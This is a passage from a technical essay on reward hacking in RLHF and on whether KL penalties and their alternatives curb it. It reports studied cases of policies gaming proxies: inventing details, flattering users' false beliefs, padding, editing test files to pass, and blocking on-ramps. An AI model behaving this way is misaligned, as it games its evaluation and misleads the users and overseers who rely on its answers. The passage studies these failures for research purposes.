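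Independence is a demanding assumption, but it is not enough to assume instead that the error averages zero at every level of gold reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with gold reward between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. Suppose a developer keeps only responses with a proxy reward above 4. About 1.8% of responses pass because of a large positive error, and only 0.003% because their gold reward is above 4, so those that pass have an average gold reward of about 0.3. As the cutoff rises, this average approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because responses with gold reward near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass. With an independent error, the average would instead grow without limit.

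For a manipulation cost, how the reward model's errors are distributed across responses matters more than how large they are. Independent errors make the reward less informative, but they don't reward the policy for producing worse responses. A policy can exploit errors that are large for a particular kind of mediocre response. A KL budget limits how far the policy can move from the reference, but it doesn't change which responses score highest.

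### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 2 chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a reference policy.

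They also searched directly for high-scoring strings, since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail. The best string they found was so improbable under Llama 2 that giving it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising average reward by only 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, which does not match its own inputs.) If rewards were normally distributed, the same KL divergence could raise average reward by more than five standard deviations. This string was therefore a very inefficient exploit, unlike those in the theorem, which need almost no KL divergence.

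The evidence favors light tails, but it is limited. A sample of 16,000 texts will usually miss a behavior with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, yet a KL divergence of 11.5 nats is enough to make that behavior routine. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. Light-tailed scores also make light-tailed errors likely but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

If the errors have light tails, they probably depend on quality, because independent light-tailed errors would not have produced the falls in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues favor this explanation, but say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

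Future rewards may have heavier tails. The natural reward for an agent that trades stocks is its profit, and financial returns have heavy tails. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would restore the square-root bound, with half the range as σ. But the agent would then have no incentive to limit how far a loss went beyond that range.

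## Whether the penalty falls harder on gaming than on improvement

A KL budget limits how far a policy moves from the reference, but a developer also cares whether the policy's responses get better. In strategic classification, a cost steers agents toward improvement if it is higher for gaming than for improvement. The KL penalty would likewise favor improvement if it were larger for responses that only score well than for responses that are better.

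### When studying pays

Kleinberg and Raghavan model a student who divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The teacher sees only the marks for a test and for homework, and decides how much each counts toward the grade. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark. (A price for each unit of effort would lead to the same behavior as a fixed amount.)

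Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. Studying is the slower way to raise either mark alone. But if each mark counts for half the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student studies. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points while studying still adds 2, so the student cheats.

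If studying added only 1 point to each mark, no choice of weights would get the student to study. The student could replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, earn the same marks, and use the remaining 20 minutes to earn more. With the original numbers, the replacement takes 80 minutes, so suitable weights exist. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a general version of this comparison determines whether suitable weights exist for any number of activities and marks. They also prove that if some rule that rewards higher marks can induce a given mix of effort, a weighted sum can too.

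This condition depends on how productive studying is compared with cheating and copying, not on the total amount of effort. Halving the time students have, or making every hour twice as burdensome, does not affect whether a teacher can get them to study. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to pass-or-fail decisions, more general costs, and agents who do not fully understand the classifier.

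### Costs and causes

The example from Miller and colleagues of a classifier that looks only at a symptom of quality shows how much the outcome depends on the cost function. Call the symptom Z and the cause of quality X. For a software engineer, X might be practice and Z a polished portfolio. One version of their cost for changing X by u and Z by v is

½ · [u² + 2k·u·v + (1 + k²)·v²],

where k is negative if changing both features together is cheaper than changing them separately.

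The applicant's best response is to raise Z by 1 and change X by −k. If k is −0.5, the applicant practices more and quality rises by 0.5. If k is 0.5, the applicant practices less and quality falls by 0.5. In both cases the score rises by 1 and the applicant spends 0.5, so an observer who knew only the score and the spending could not tell whether quality had risen or fallen.

Several earlier models of strategic classification use a cost that grows with the improvement in quality and is zero for changes that don't improve it. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could construct such a cost function could use it to discover which features cause quality, since only changes to those features would have a nonzero cost. Constructing the function therefore requires causal knowledge.

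To make the penalty larger for gaming than for improvement, an RLHF developer would need to know which changes to a response improve it, and could then build that knowledge into the reward model too. The KL penalty is computed only from the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to a response. This makes it easy to apply but leaves it with little information for telling gaming from improvement.

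### Equal scores, equal treatment

Under the optimal policy, the log-odds between two responses shift from their reference values by the difference in their proxy rewards divided by β. The shift doesn't depend on gold reward, so a good answer and a bad one with the same proxy reward keep the odds they had under the reference policy. *GARDO* (2025) states the same result for image generators and adds that if two images are equally likely under the reference model, which one becomes more likely depends only on proxy reward.

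The size of the penalty does not depend on gold reward either. At the optimum, the penalty is largest for the response the reward model scores highest, whether that score comes from gaming or improvement. The next table shows this for the better answer B and the padded answer C in the four-response example.

| β | Share of B (better) | Share of C (padded) | B divided by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.200 | 0.099 | 2.02 |
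| 2 | 0.274 | 0.135 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 2.02 |

Raising β changes how often the policy gives B and C, but not their ratio. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies this to programs that accept or reject answers. All accepted answers to a prompt have the same reward, so for every β, the optimal policy has the same share of wrong answers among them as the reference policy.

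Suppose C were the better answer and B the padded one, with everything else the same. The optimal policy would stay the same, because neither answer's proxy reward or base rate would change. At β = 1, however, gold reward would fall from 0.097 to −0.017, instead of from 0.198 to 0.149. Gold reward fell less in the original example only because the reference policy gave the good answer twice as often as the padded one.

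### What base rates can separate

The KL penalty can therefore favor improvement over gaming if gaming is rarer under the reference policy. There is some reason to expect that it is rarer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimization pushes a policy toward kinds of output that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where the model's scores are least reliable. Exploit D fits this description. Its base rate is 1/200 of B's, so the optimized policy produces it less often than B until β falls below about 0.75.

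Their survey also lists long-windedness and flattery among the most common forms of gaming, and these are not rare in ordinary writing. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how the base rate affects the growth of such a behavior. They study responses that endorse a user's false belief. If such responses have a base rate of p, light optimization raises their frequency by about

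p · (1 − p) · (their lead in average proxy reward) / β.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and β is 1. Agreement with the user's mistake then rises from a base rate of 1% to about 1.2%, or from a base rate of 50% to about 55%. The odds grow by the same factor in both cases, but many more users notice the second. If the reference policy keeps giving the correct answer whatever the user believes, p is close to zero and training has almost nothing to amplify.

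This approximation uses average rewards, which can be misleading under stronger optimization. Shapira and colleagues show that a few flattering responses with extremely high scores can make flattery more common, even if flattering responses score lower on average. In that case, a low base rate gives weaker protection, as it did against D.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides evidence that the starting model matters. In its experiment, a model can earn full proxy reward without solving a problem by editing a file, such as the one containing the tests. When *Countdown-Code* removed examples of this cheating from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero throughout the run and true reward reached about 0.78. This result came from changing how the model behaved before reinforcement learning, rather than from penalizing its movement afterward.

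*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that when a developer lacks a good starting model, a strong divergence penalty keeps the policy close to poor behavior, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the proxy.

### A rare error and a common one

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares the two situations using two proxies and a model with five possible outputs, which is small enough to calculate exactly. One proxy overrates outputs d and e, which are poor and rare under the reference policy. The other overrates output a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the reference policy produces.

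| Output | π_ref | Gold reward | Proxy with a rare error | Proxy with a common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The next table applies the formula for the optimal policy to these numbers.

| β | Rare error: KL (nats) | Rare error: gold reward | Common error: KL (nats) | Common error: gold reward |
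|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.17 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 2.66 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

With the rare error, gold reward more than doubles before it falls, because b and c, which really are better than a, gain probability first. A developer who chose β well would keep most of this gain. With the common error, gold reward falls from the start, and the best penalty is so large that the policy never leaves the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling produces the same two patterns.

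A developer who watched only KL divergence would worry more about the policy that exploits the rare error, even though the policy that exploits the common error can end up with lower gold reward. The reference already makes the common error half the time, so a policy that makes it more often cannot exceed a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, even as gold reward falls to zero. With the rare error, gold reward is still above its starting level at 2.66 nats.

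Wahi gives an even simpler case in which a smaller divergence comes with more gaming. Three outputs are equally likely under the reference policy and equally worthless, but the proxy gives the second one a score of 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.28 nats from the reference and has a lower proxy reward than the reference does. A policy with probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 is only 0.013 nats away but has a higher proxy reward, with no improvement in quality.

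The covariance between proxy and gold reward under the reference policy would have been a better warning than the divergence, because its sign correctly predicts whether gold reward rises or falls at first. The covariance is 0.10 for the proxy with the rare error and −0.03 for the other.

### How training departs from the optimum

These results describe the optimal policy, but a real training run may stop far from it, which in one respect strengthens the protection from low base rates. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study a simplified policy that follows the exact gradient of proxy reward without a KL penalty. They prove that if the proxy is wrong only about outputs that are sufficiently rare at the start, the policy stays close, for a limited time, to one trained on true reward. An output's effect on the gradient is proportional to its current probability,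 so the probability of a rare exploit grows slowly at first.

The guarantee weakens quickly because the base rate it allows shrinks exponentially with training time. It also doesn't cover errors on common outputs, which Shang and colleagues find harmful even when the proxy does not score those outputs highest. In their example, the best output has a reward of 1, a common one has 0.8, and all others have −1. The policy first concentrates on the common output and can stay there arbitrarily long if the best one is rare enough. If that common output is actually bad and the proxy overrates it, training stalls on it.

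They saw something similar in a language model that earned half its reward for satisfying each of two constraints on its responses. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, it could learn that one and neglect the other. In a separate test, though, giving less weight to a reward model's errors on improbable outputs did not consistently improve predictions of how well the reward model would train a policy, so base rates are evidently not the only factor in practice.

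Li and colleagues found another departure from the optimum. They trained a very small language model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, again without a KL penalty. The checking program accepted the correct answer to each problem and one wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong, a share that would not change at the optimum. It fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer. When all the problems shared the same wrong answer, it averaged 16% over ten runs, but the median was 11% and the runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With triple the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points.

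This happens because the same weights handle every problem. When the checker accepts a wrong answer to one problem, training makes that answer more likely on the others too, and when the checker rejects it, training makes it less likely. A trick that works on only one problem is therefore mostly rejected, whereas one that works on every problem is never rejected. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

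Training can therefore affect gaming and improvement differently even when they earn the same reward, but the difference depends on how widely a trick works rather than how bad it is. Padding and flattery work on almost any prompt, so if the result carries over from multiplication to conversation, training amplifies this kind of gaming most.

### Rent-seeking policies

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from RLHF is gaming, and what kind of gaming it is. They borrow their terms from the economics of regulation, treating the policy as a firm and the reward model as its regulator. They call the gap between proxy and gold reward "rent" and measure it in standard deviations.

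The team used small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families. After the same fine-tuning, models from all three families answered 20,000 prompts. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters each then scored the answers, and the average of their scores served as the gold reward. This produced 111,515 labeled comparisons for training proxies. The Qwen proxy learned faster than the others, so the team gave it fewer comparisons until it matched the Llama proxy's accuracy of 79.8% on held-out comparisons.

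The team then trained Qwen and Llama policies against each of these two proxies for 600 steps, with β at 0.005 and three runs for each pairing. To check the gold reward, they used language models from a different family to compare pairs of answers, and the results matched the gold reward about 86% of the time.

Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, this share was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. The early gains were nearly all improvement, but gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all of the late gains came from gaming. The share depended more on the policy than on the proxy. Wang and colleagues think the Llama policies had larger shares because they started weaker and had less real quality to gain.

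To see what the policies had learned, the team asked them about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist, and separately asked 300 factual questions.

| Policy | Proxy | Gain not matched by gold reward | Invents details | Gives no answer to factual questions | Answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
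| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Neither proxy could check facts, but they rewarded different answers. The Qwen proxy scored invented details about half a standard deviation or more above an honest admission of uncertainty, and policies trained against it invented details almost every time. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as an explanation of how to look something up. Policies trained against it invented far less, but they also stopped answering questions they had previously answered correctly.

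The result was different for responses that agreed with a user's wrong answer. Their gold rewards were 0.40 to 1.43 lower than those of other responses, but their proxy rewards were nearly the same. Training hardly changed how strongly a wrong suggestion swayed the policies' answers, so the existing flattery remained despite the penalty. The odds formula predicts this when gaming and improvement have equal proxy scores, since neither should become more likely relative to the other.

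The team also removed particular features from finished answers and rescored them. Lists, headings and other formatting accounted for 35% of the additional rent of Qwen policies trained against the Qwen proxy, but at most 4% with the Llama proxy. Formatting contributed no rent when the team used best-of-n on the untrained Qwen model, so the policies had learned to gain rent this way.

The fabrication results show that base rates can be a very poor guide to quality. On these questions, the penalty is many times larger for honesty than for gaming. If the starting rates in the table applied to every prompt, a Qwen policy could always invent details at a KL divergence of log(1/0.83), or 0.19 nats, and a Llama policy could do so at 0.05 nats. Never inventing details would require at least 1.8 nats for Qwen and 3.0 for Llama.

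At β = 0.005, even the 3.0-nat divergence would lower the objective by only 0.015, while the Qwen proxy scored invented details about half a point higher. The Llama proxy could therefore move policies away from their old habit as easily as the Qwen proxy could strengthen it.

### Whether the penalty limited the damage

Wang and colleagues nevertheless credit the KL penalty with preventing a collapse. In their main runs, gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. About two-thirds of the time, their judges preferred the final answers of the Qwen policies trained against the Qwen proxy to the original answers. A penalty that does not distinguish gaming from improvement could still be useful if it stops a policy after most of the improvement but before gaming does much harm.

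Their evidence for this comes from comparing penalty strengths. With β at 0.001, gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak. With β at 0.01 and at 0.05, it fell by at most 0.007. One would expect this pattern if the penalty limited the damage, but the comparison is weak. The run at 0.001 was exploratory, the two stronger settings had one run each, and the fall of 0.067 is within the range of falls in the main runs at 0.005. The team's method also gives an average fall of about 0.02 when there is no real fall.

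A small fall is also ambiguous. If the penalty works like early stopping, as it did for Gao and colleagues, a policy with a high β may show no fall because it never reached the peak. Comparing peak heights as well as falls would show whether the penalty preserved quality or only prevented change.

It is hard to explain this by saying that the penalty kept the policies close to their starting point, because their KL divergences were between 112 and 261 nats by the end of training. Even at 112 nats, the square-root bound would allow gold reward to fall by about 15 standard deviations. Something else must have kept it from falling. These proxies may have had few errors as damaging as the exploit D, or 600 steps may have been too few to find them. The penalty may have helped by slowing the search, but the theory of KL budgets doesn't guarantee that.

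Liu and colleagues found no such benefit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a judge that scored answers without reasoning first, and tried penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by their gold judge, was similar in every run. Ackermann and colleagues, however, found that the penalty kept a model from losing nearly all its ability to solve word problems. The benefit varies from one reward model to another, although coefficients from different experiments are not directly comparable because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards.

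The plateau also hides serious losses. Under the same penalty that was supposed to limit the damage, Llama policies trained against the Llama proxy went from answering 35% of factual questions correctly to 2%. Average gold reward did not show this drop because few of the evaluation prompts tested factual accuracy.

Some of Wang and colleagues' other runs show that a penalty aimed at gaming requires checks against the gold reward. The training program checked a random fraction of responses, replaced their proxy rewards with their gold rewards, and subtracted a fine from any whose rent was unusually high. The fine depended on rent rather than on how rare a response was under the reference policy, so a common kind of padding could incur it and an honest answer would not incur it just for being rare.

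Checking 20% of responses lowered the unmatched share of the gain from 41% to 11%, and the judges then preferred the trained policy to the original 71% of the time instead of 67%. Checking only 2%, with fines ten times as large, halved the unmatched share but left the judges' preference almost unchanged. The few very large fines made the training signal erratic. Checking 20% required gold rewards for about 61,000 responses in a single run, which a reward model can supply but a team of human judges could not easily.

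## Penalties other than KL divergence

Checking a policy against gold reward is expensive, so several teams have looked for a better penalty that can be computed without such checks. They keep the form of the training objective but replace KL divergence with another measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence and chi-squared divergence both depend on w, a response's new probability divided by its reference probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define chi-squared divergence as

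D = ½ · Σ π_ref(y) · [w(y) − 1]².

Chi-squared divergence penalizes a weight of w by ½(w − 1)² (some authors omit the ½), while KL divergence penalizes it by w · log w − w + 1. The two penalties are almost equal when w is near 1, but the chi-squared penalty grows much faster as w increases. The next table compares them for the four-response example, using the policy optimal under the KL penalty at β = 1.

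| Response | Weight w | KL charge | Chi-squared charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| B, better | 1.64 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| C, padded | 1.64 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| D, exploit | 89 | 313 | 3,902 |

The penalty for the exploit is about 12 times as high, while the other penalties hardly change. The divergence averaged over the reference population rises from 0.43 to 4.02.

A policy trained with the chi-squared penalty would not give D so often in the first place. Its optimal weights are

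w(y) = 1 + [r(y) − average r] / β,

where the average is over the reference policy's responses. (If this makes a weight negative, the response gets zero probability and the others adjust.) The weight grows in proportion to proxy reward, instead of exponentially.

| β | Share of D, KL | Gold reward, KL | Share of D, chi-squared | Gold reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 0.15 | 0.6% | 0.33 |
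| 0.5 | 88% | −1.71 | 1.0% | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | −2.00 | 1.7% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 100% | −2.00 | 4.3% | 0.55 |

Gold reward peaks at about 0.62, compared with 0.26 under the KL penalty, and a developer can set β far from its best value without a severe loss of gold reward.

The chi-squared penalty still does not account for quality. B stays about twice as common as C, as it does under the KL penalty. If D were a good answer with a gold reward of 5, the chi-squared penalty would suppress it just as much, and gold reward at β = 1 would be 0.37 instead of 0.77 under the KL penalty.

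Chi-squared divergence resembles a real expense more than KL divergence does in one respect and less in another. For a policy that always shows a behavior with base rate p, it is ½(1/p − 1), so it grows with rarity about as fast as the effort of blind search, which KL divergence understates. But the price of a book is the same for the first buyer and the thousandth, while the chi-squared penalty rises faster than the behavior's frequency. For a behavior with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for reaching a frequency of 20% is about four times the penalty for reaching 10%.

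Chi-squared divergence also limits reward more reliably than KL divergence does. The rise in average reward equals the covariance between w and the reward under the reference policy, so it is at most σ√(2D), where σ is the reward's standard deviation under that policy. This bound holds whenever σ is finite, which includes many heavy-tailed rewards whose average can rise without limit under a fixed KL budget.

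### A guarantee that depends on coverage

The same reasoning limits how wrong a reward model can be on a new policy's responses. If the model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most ε√C, where C is the average of w over the new policy's responses and equals 1 + 2D. Huang and colleagues call C a coverage coefficient because it is low when the reference policy often gives the responses that the new policy favors. In the four-response example, ε is 0.38 and the KL-optimal policy at β = 1 has a C of 9, so the average error could be as high as 1.16, though it is actually 0.79.

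A chi-squared penalty thus acts as an allowance for errors in the reward model. It is better justified than the KL penalty, but it differs from a manipulation cost. A manipulation cost, such as the price of books, reflects how hard it is for a household to change its features, whereas the chi-squared penalty reflects how little the developer knows about the true reward of the outputs the policy shifts toward.

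Huang and colleagues turn the idea into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. They replace log w with w + log w, which amounts to applying a chi-squared penalty and a KL penalty together. The KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires.

With a suitable β, the gold reward of a policy trained with χPO provably falls short of any other policy's by at most a constant times √(C*/n), where n is the number of comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy and C* is the other policy's coverage coefficient. A policy that always gives a response with a base rate of 1 in 5 has a C* of 5. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, C* is 1,000, and the same guarantee requires 200 times as many comparisons. χPO can therefore nearly match the reward of good responses that the data cover well, but the guarantee is weak for good responses that the data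 rarely include. DPO's data requirement depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could learn, even if a good policy is well covered.

One of their examples, with 100 comparisons, shows the difference. A safe response has a base rate of 1 in 2 and a gold reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a base rate of 1 in 200, one with a gold reward of 1 and the other with a gold reward of 0. All remaining responses also have a gold reward of 0. About 13% of the time, the data include neither rare response, and the reward model may then rank them in the wrong order. When that happens, the KL-optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare response 60% of the time and has a gold reward of 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.255. With the combined penalty, the policy gives that response 3% of the time and has a gold reward of 0.47. Even with the best β for each method, chosen in hindsight,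 the KL penalty reaches about 0.42 and the combined penalty 0.48.

The theorem is limited in practice because its constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on C*, which a developer does not know. It also assumes that a single score explains people's choices. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have such a guarantee when preferences can be circular, with people preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

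They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With each method at its best setting, the difference is within the noise. Poor settings do much less harm to χPO, although it still lost 8.5 points when trained too long. The comparison somewhat favors χPO, because adding a second penalty at the same β makes the total penalty stronger.

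### Correlation that breaks under optimization

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives its chi-squared divergence penalty from a definition of reward hacking. The definition counts a reward as a proxy only if it correlates positively with gold reward under the reference policy. This excludes cases such as training a policy on the exact opposite of gold reward, which would lower gold reward but which nobody would call hacking a proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for a proxy ends up with less gold reward than the reference policy.

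In the traffic example, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, and the true aim is short commutes. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, when people drive normally, faster traffic gets them home sooner. But a policy trained on average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps. Cars on the highway then moved freely while those on the ramps stood still, so higher average speed no longer meant shorter commutes.

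This definition of hacking excludes some gaming. The rent-seeking policies of Wang and colleagues would not count as hacking, because their gold reward ended above its starting level, even though about half of their gain in proxy reward was gaming. Wahi's proxy that overrates a common, worthless output would not count as a proxy, because its correlation with gold reward is negative. The definition covers cases in which the proxy is right on balance about ordinary behavior and wrong about unusual behavior, where penalizing rarity makes most sense.

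The correlation, written ρ, leads to a bound. Let G be the rise in average proxy reward and H the rise in average gold reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

H ≥ (1/ρ) · [G − √((1 − ρ²) · 2D)].

A developer who knows ρ can compute the right side without further gold rewards. If the right side is positive, the policy has improved. In the four-response example, ρ is 0.66. For the chi-squared-optimal policy at β = 1, the bound guarantees that gold reward rises by at least 0.07, and it actually rises by 0.13. For the KL-optimal policy, the bound allows gold reward to fall by as much as 0.49, and it actually falls by 0.05.

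Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case over all gold rewards with correlation ρ:

H ≥ ρ · G − √(1 − ρ²) · √(2D − G²).

The first term is the part of gold reward that moves with the proxy. The second is the most that the rest of gold reward could fall. For the chi-squared-optimal policy at β = 1, the weights are a linear function of proxy reward, so 2D equals G² and the second term is zero. Gold reward therefore rises by exactly 0.13, as would any other gold reward with the same correlation and standard deviation. Under the KL penalty, the change can differ between such gold rewards.

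The weak point is that ρ is hard to estimate. A sample of 100 responses usually contains no D, and without D the correlation appears to be 0.77 instead of 0.66, so the developer would choose too weak a penalty. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled method for choosing ρ. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward.

### The states a policy visits

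A chatbot that answers a single prompt takes only one action, but an agent that acts repeatedly also changes the situations it will face. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a controller to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

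For example, suppose the reference policy makes an irreversible mistake at 1 step in 1,000 and a new policy makes it at 1 step in 100. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.014 nats, but after 100 steps the new policy has a 63% chance of having made the mistake, compared with 10% for the reference policy. The total divergence, 0.89 nats, is a better warning than the per-step average, as Cohen and colleagues found with tokens.

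Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in occupancy, which is how often a policy visits each state or state-action pair. They prove that almost all penalties on actions alone cannot guarantee a lower limit on gold reward. Strategic classification also bases the cost on where an agent ends up, and a patient's glucose level is a feature in much the same sense as the number of books in a household. The occupancy penalty is closer to a manipulation cost in this respect, but it still measures rarity rather than difficulty or harm.

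They tested the penalties in five environments. Two were traffic control and glucose control. In the third, a policy set restrictions during a simulated pandemic, with a proxy that omitted the restrictions' political cost. In the fourth, a language model was trained against a small reward model, with a larger one as the gold reward. The fifth was a toy grid world in which a robot watered tomatoes but could also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looked watered. The table gives the median gold reward over five runs at each method's best penalty coefficient, and higher is better.

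| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
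| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on gold reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In glucose control, penalties on actions left patients no better off than the reference policy did, while penalties on states and actions achieved most of the possible improvement. Changing from KL to chi-squared divergence made little further difference there. The change mattered most in the tomato world, where the chi-squared policy beat even the one trained on gold reward. The results for the best coefficients are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues chose those coefficients using gold reward.

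The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, so the language-model column shows only the effect of the choice of divergence. The chi-squared advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the 0.27 spread among the KL runs. Na and colleagues later tried a chi-squared penalty on next-token probabilities. It won 54% of comparisons with the KL penalty on summaries but only 34% on dialogue. For language models, the evidence from training supports chi-squared divergence less strongly than the theory does.

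Occupancy is also hard to measure. A program can read a language model's token probabilities directly, but it has to estimate how often a policy visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to guess which of the two policies produced a given state and action, and use its odds as the estimate of w. Like a reward model, this network can make errors. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained this way still visited states that the reference policy never reached, which the bounds do not cover. The discriminator had received too few updates to recognize these states, and more updates greatly reduced the visits. In the pandemic and glucose environments they detected no such visits, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

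### Charging for distance in meaning

All these penalties compare probabilities one response or one state at a time. Na and colleagues' Wasserstein Policy Regularization instead uses a transport cost, which makes it the closest test so far of a movement-based cost in language-model training.

At each token position, the method computes the transport cost between the two policies' next-token distributions given the same preceding text. The cost of moving a unit of probability from one token to another is the distance between their embeddings in the reference model. The penalty is the sum of these transport costs over the response.

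Computing the exact transport cost over a large vocabulary at every position would take too long, so Na and colleagues add a smoothing term that favors spread-out transport plans and lets them use the fast Sinkhorn algorithm. The algorithm starts with a table of possible moves between tokens and alternately rescales the rows and columns until their totals match the two distributions. The result also gives the rate at which the transport cost would rise if the policy made each token more likely. Training subtracts β times this rate from the reward whenever the policy produces the token, just as training with a KL penalty subtracts β times the log ratio.

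Two shortcuts make this practical. The program includes only moves between each token and its 512 nearest neighbors, and it handles only the sampled token and the 128 most likely tokens under each policy individually. Training took 2.5% longer than with the KL penalty, and peak memory rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4o preferred the new method's responses to those of the KL-trained model 60.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 61.6% on dialogue. The advantage was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on summaries (53.2%) and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on dialogue (56.0%). On programming problems, a model trained with the new method solved 8.79% on its first attempt, compared with 8.32% with the KL penalty.

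The gains are consistent but modest. Each of the two main percentages rests on five samples of 50 prompts, and the reported spread reflects repeated evaluation of the models. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the Wasserstein model scored 4.27 and the KL model 4.00. But a model trained with another divergence that ignores meaning scored 4.26, so semantic distance may not explain the improvement. Na and colleagues did not track proxy and gold reward together during training, so their results show that the method can produce better responses, but not that it reduces gaming.

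The Wasserstein and KL penalties mostly rose and fell together during training, with a correlation of 0.92. The Wasserstein penalty was usually milder, especially when the policy replaced a word with a close substitute.

### Small edits and large harms

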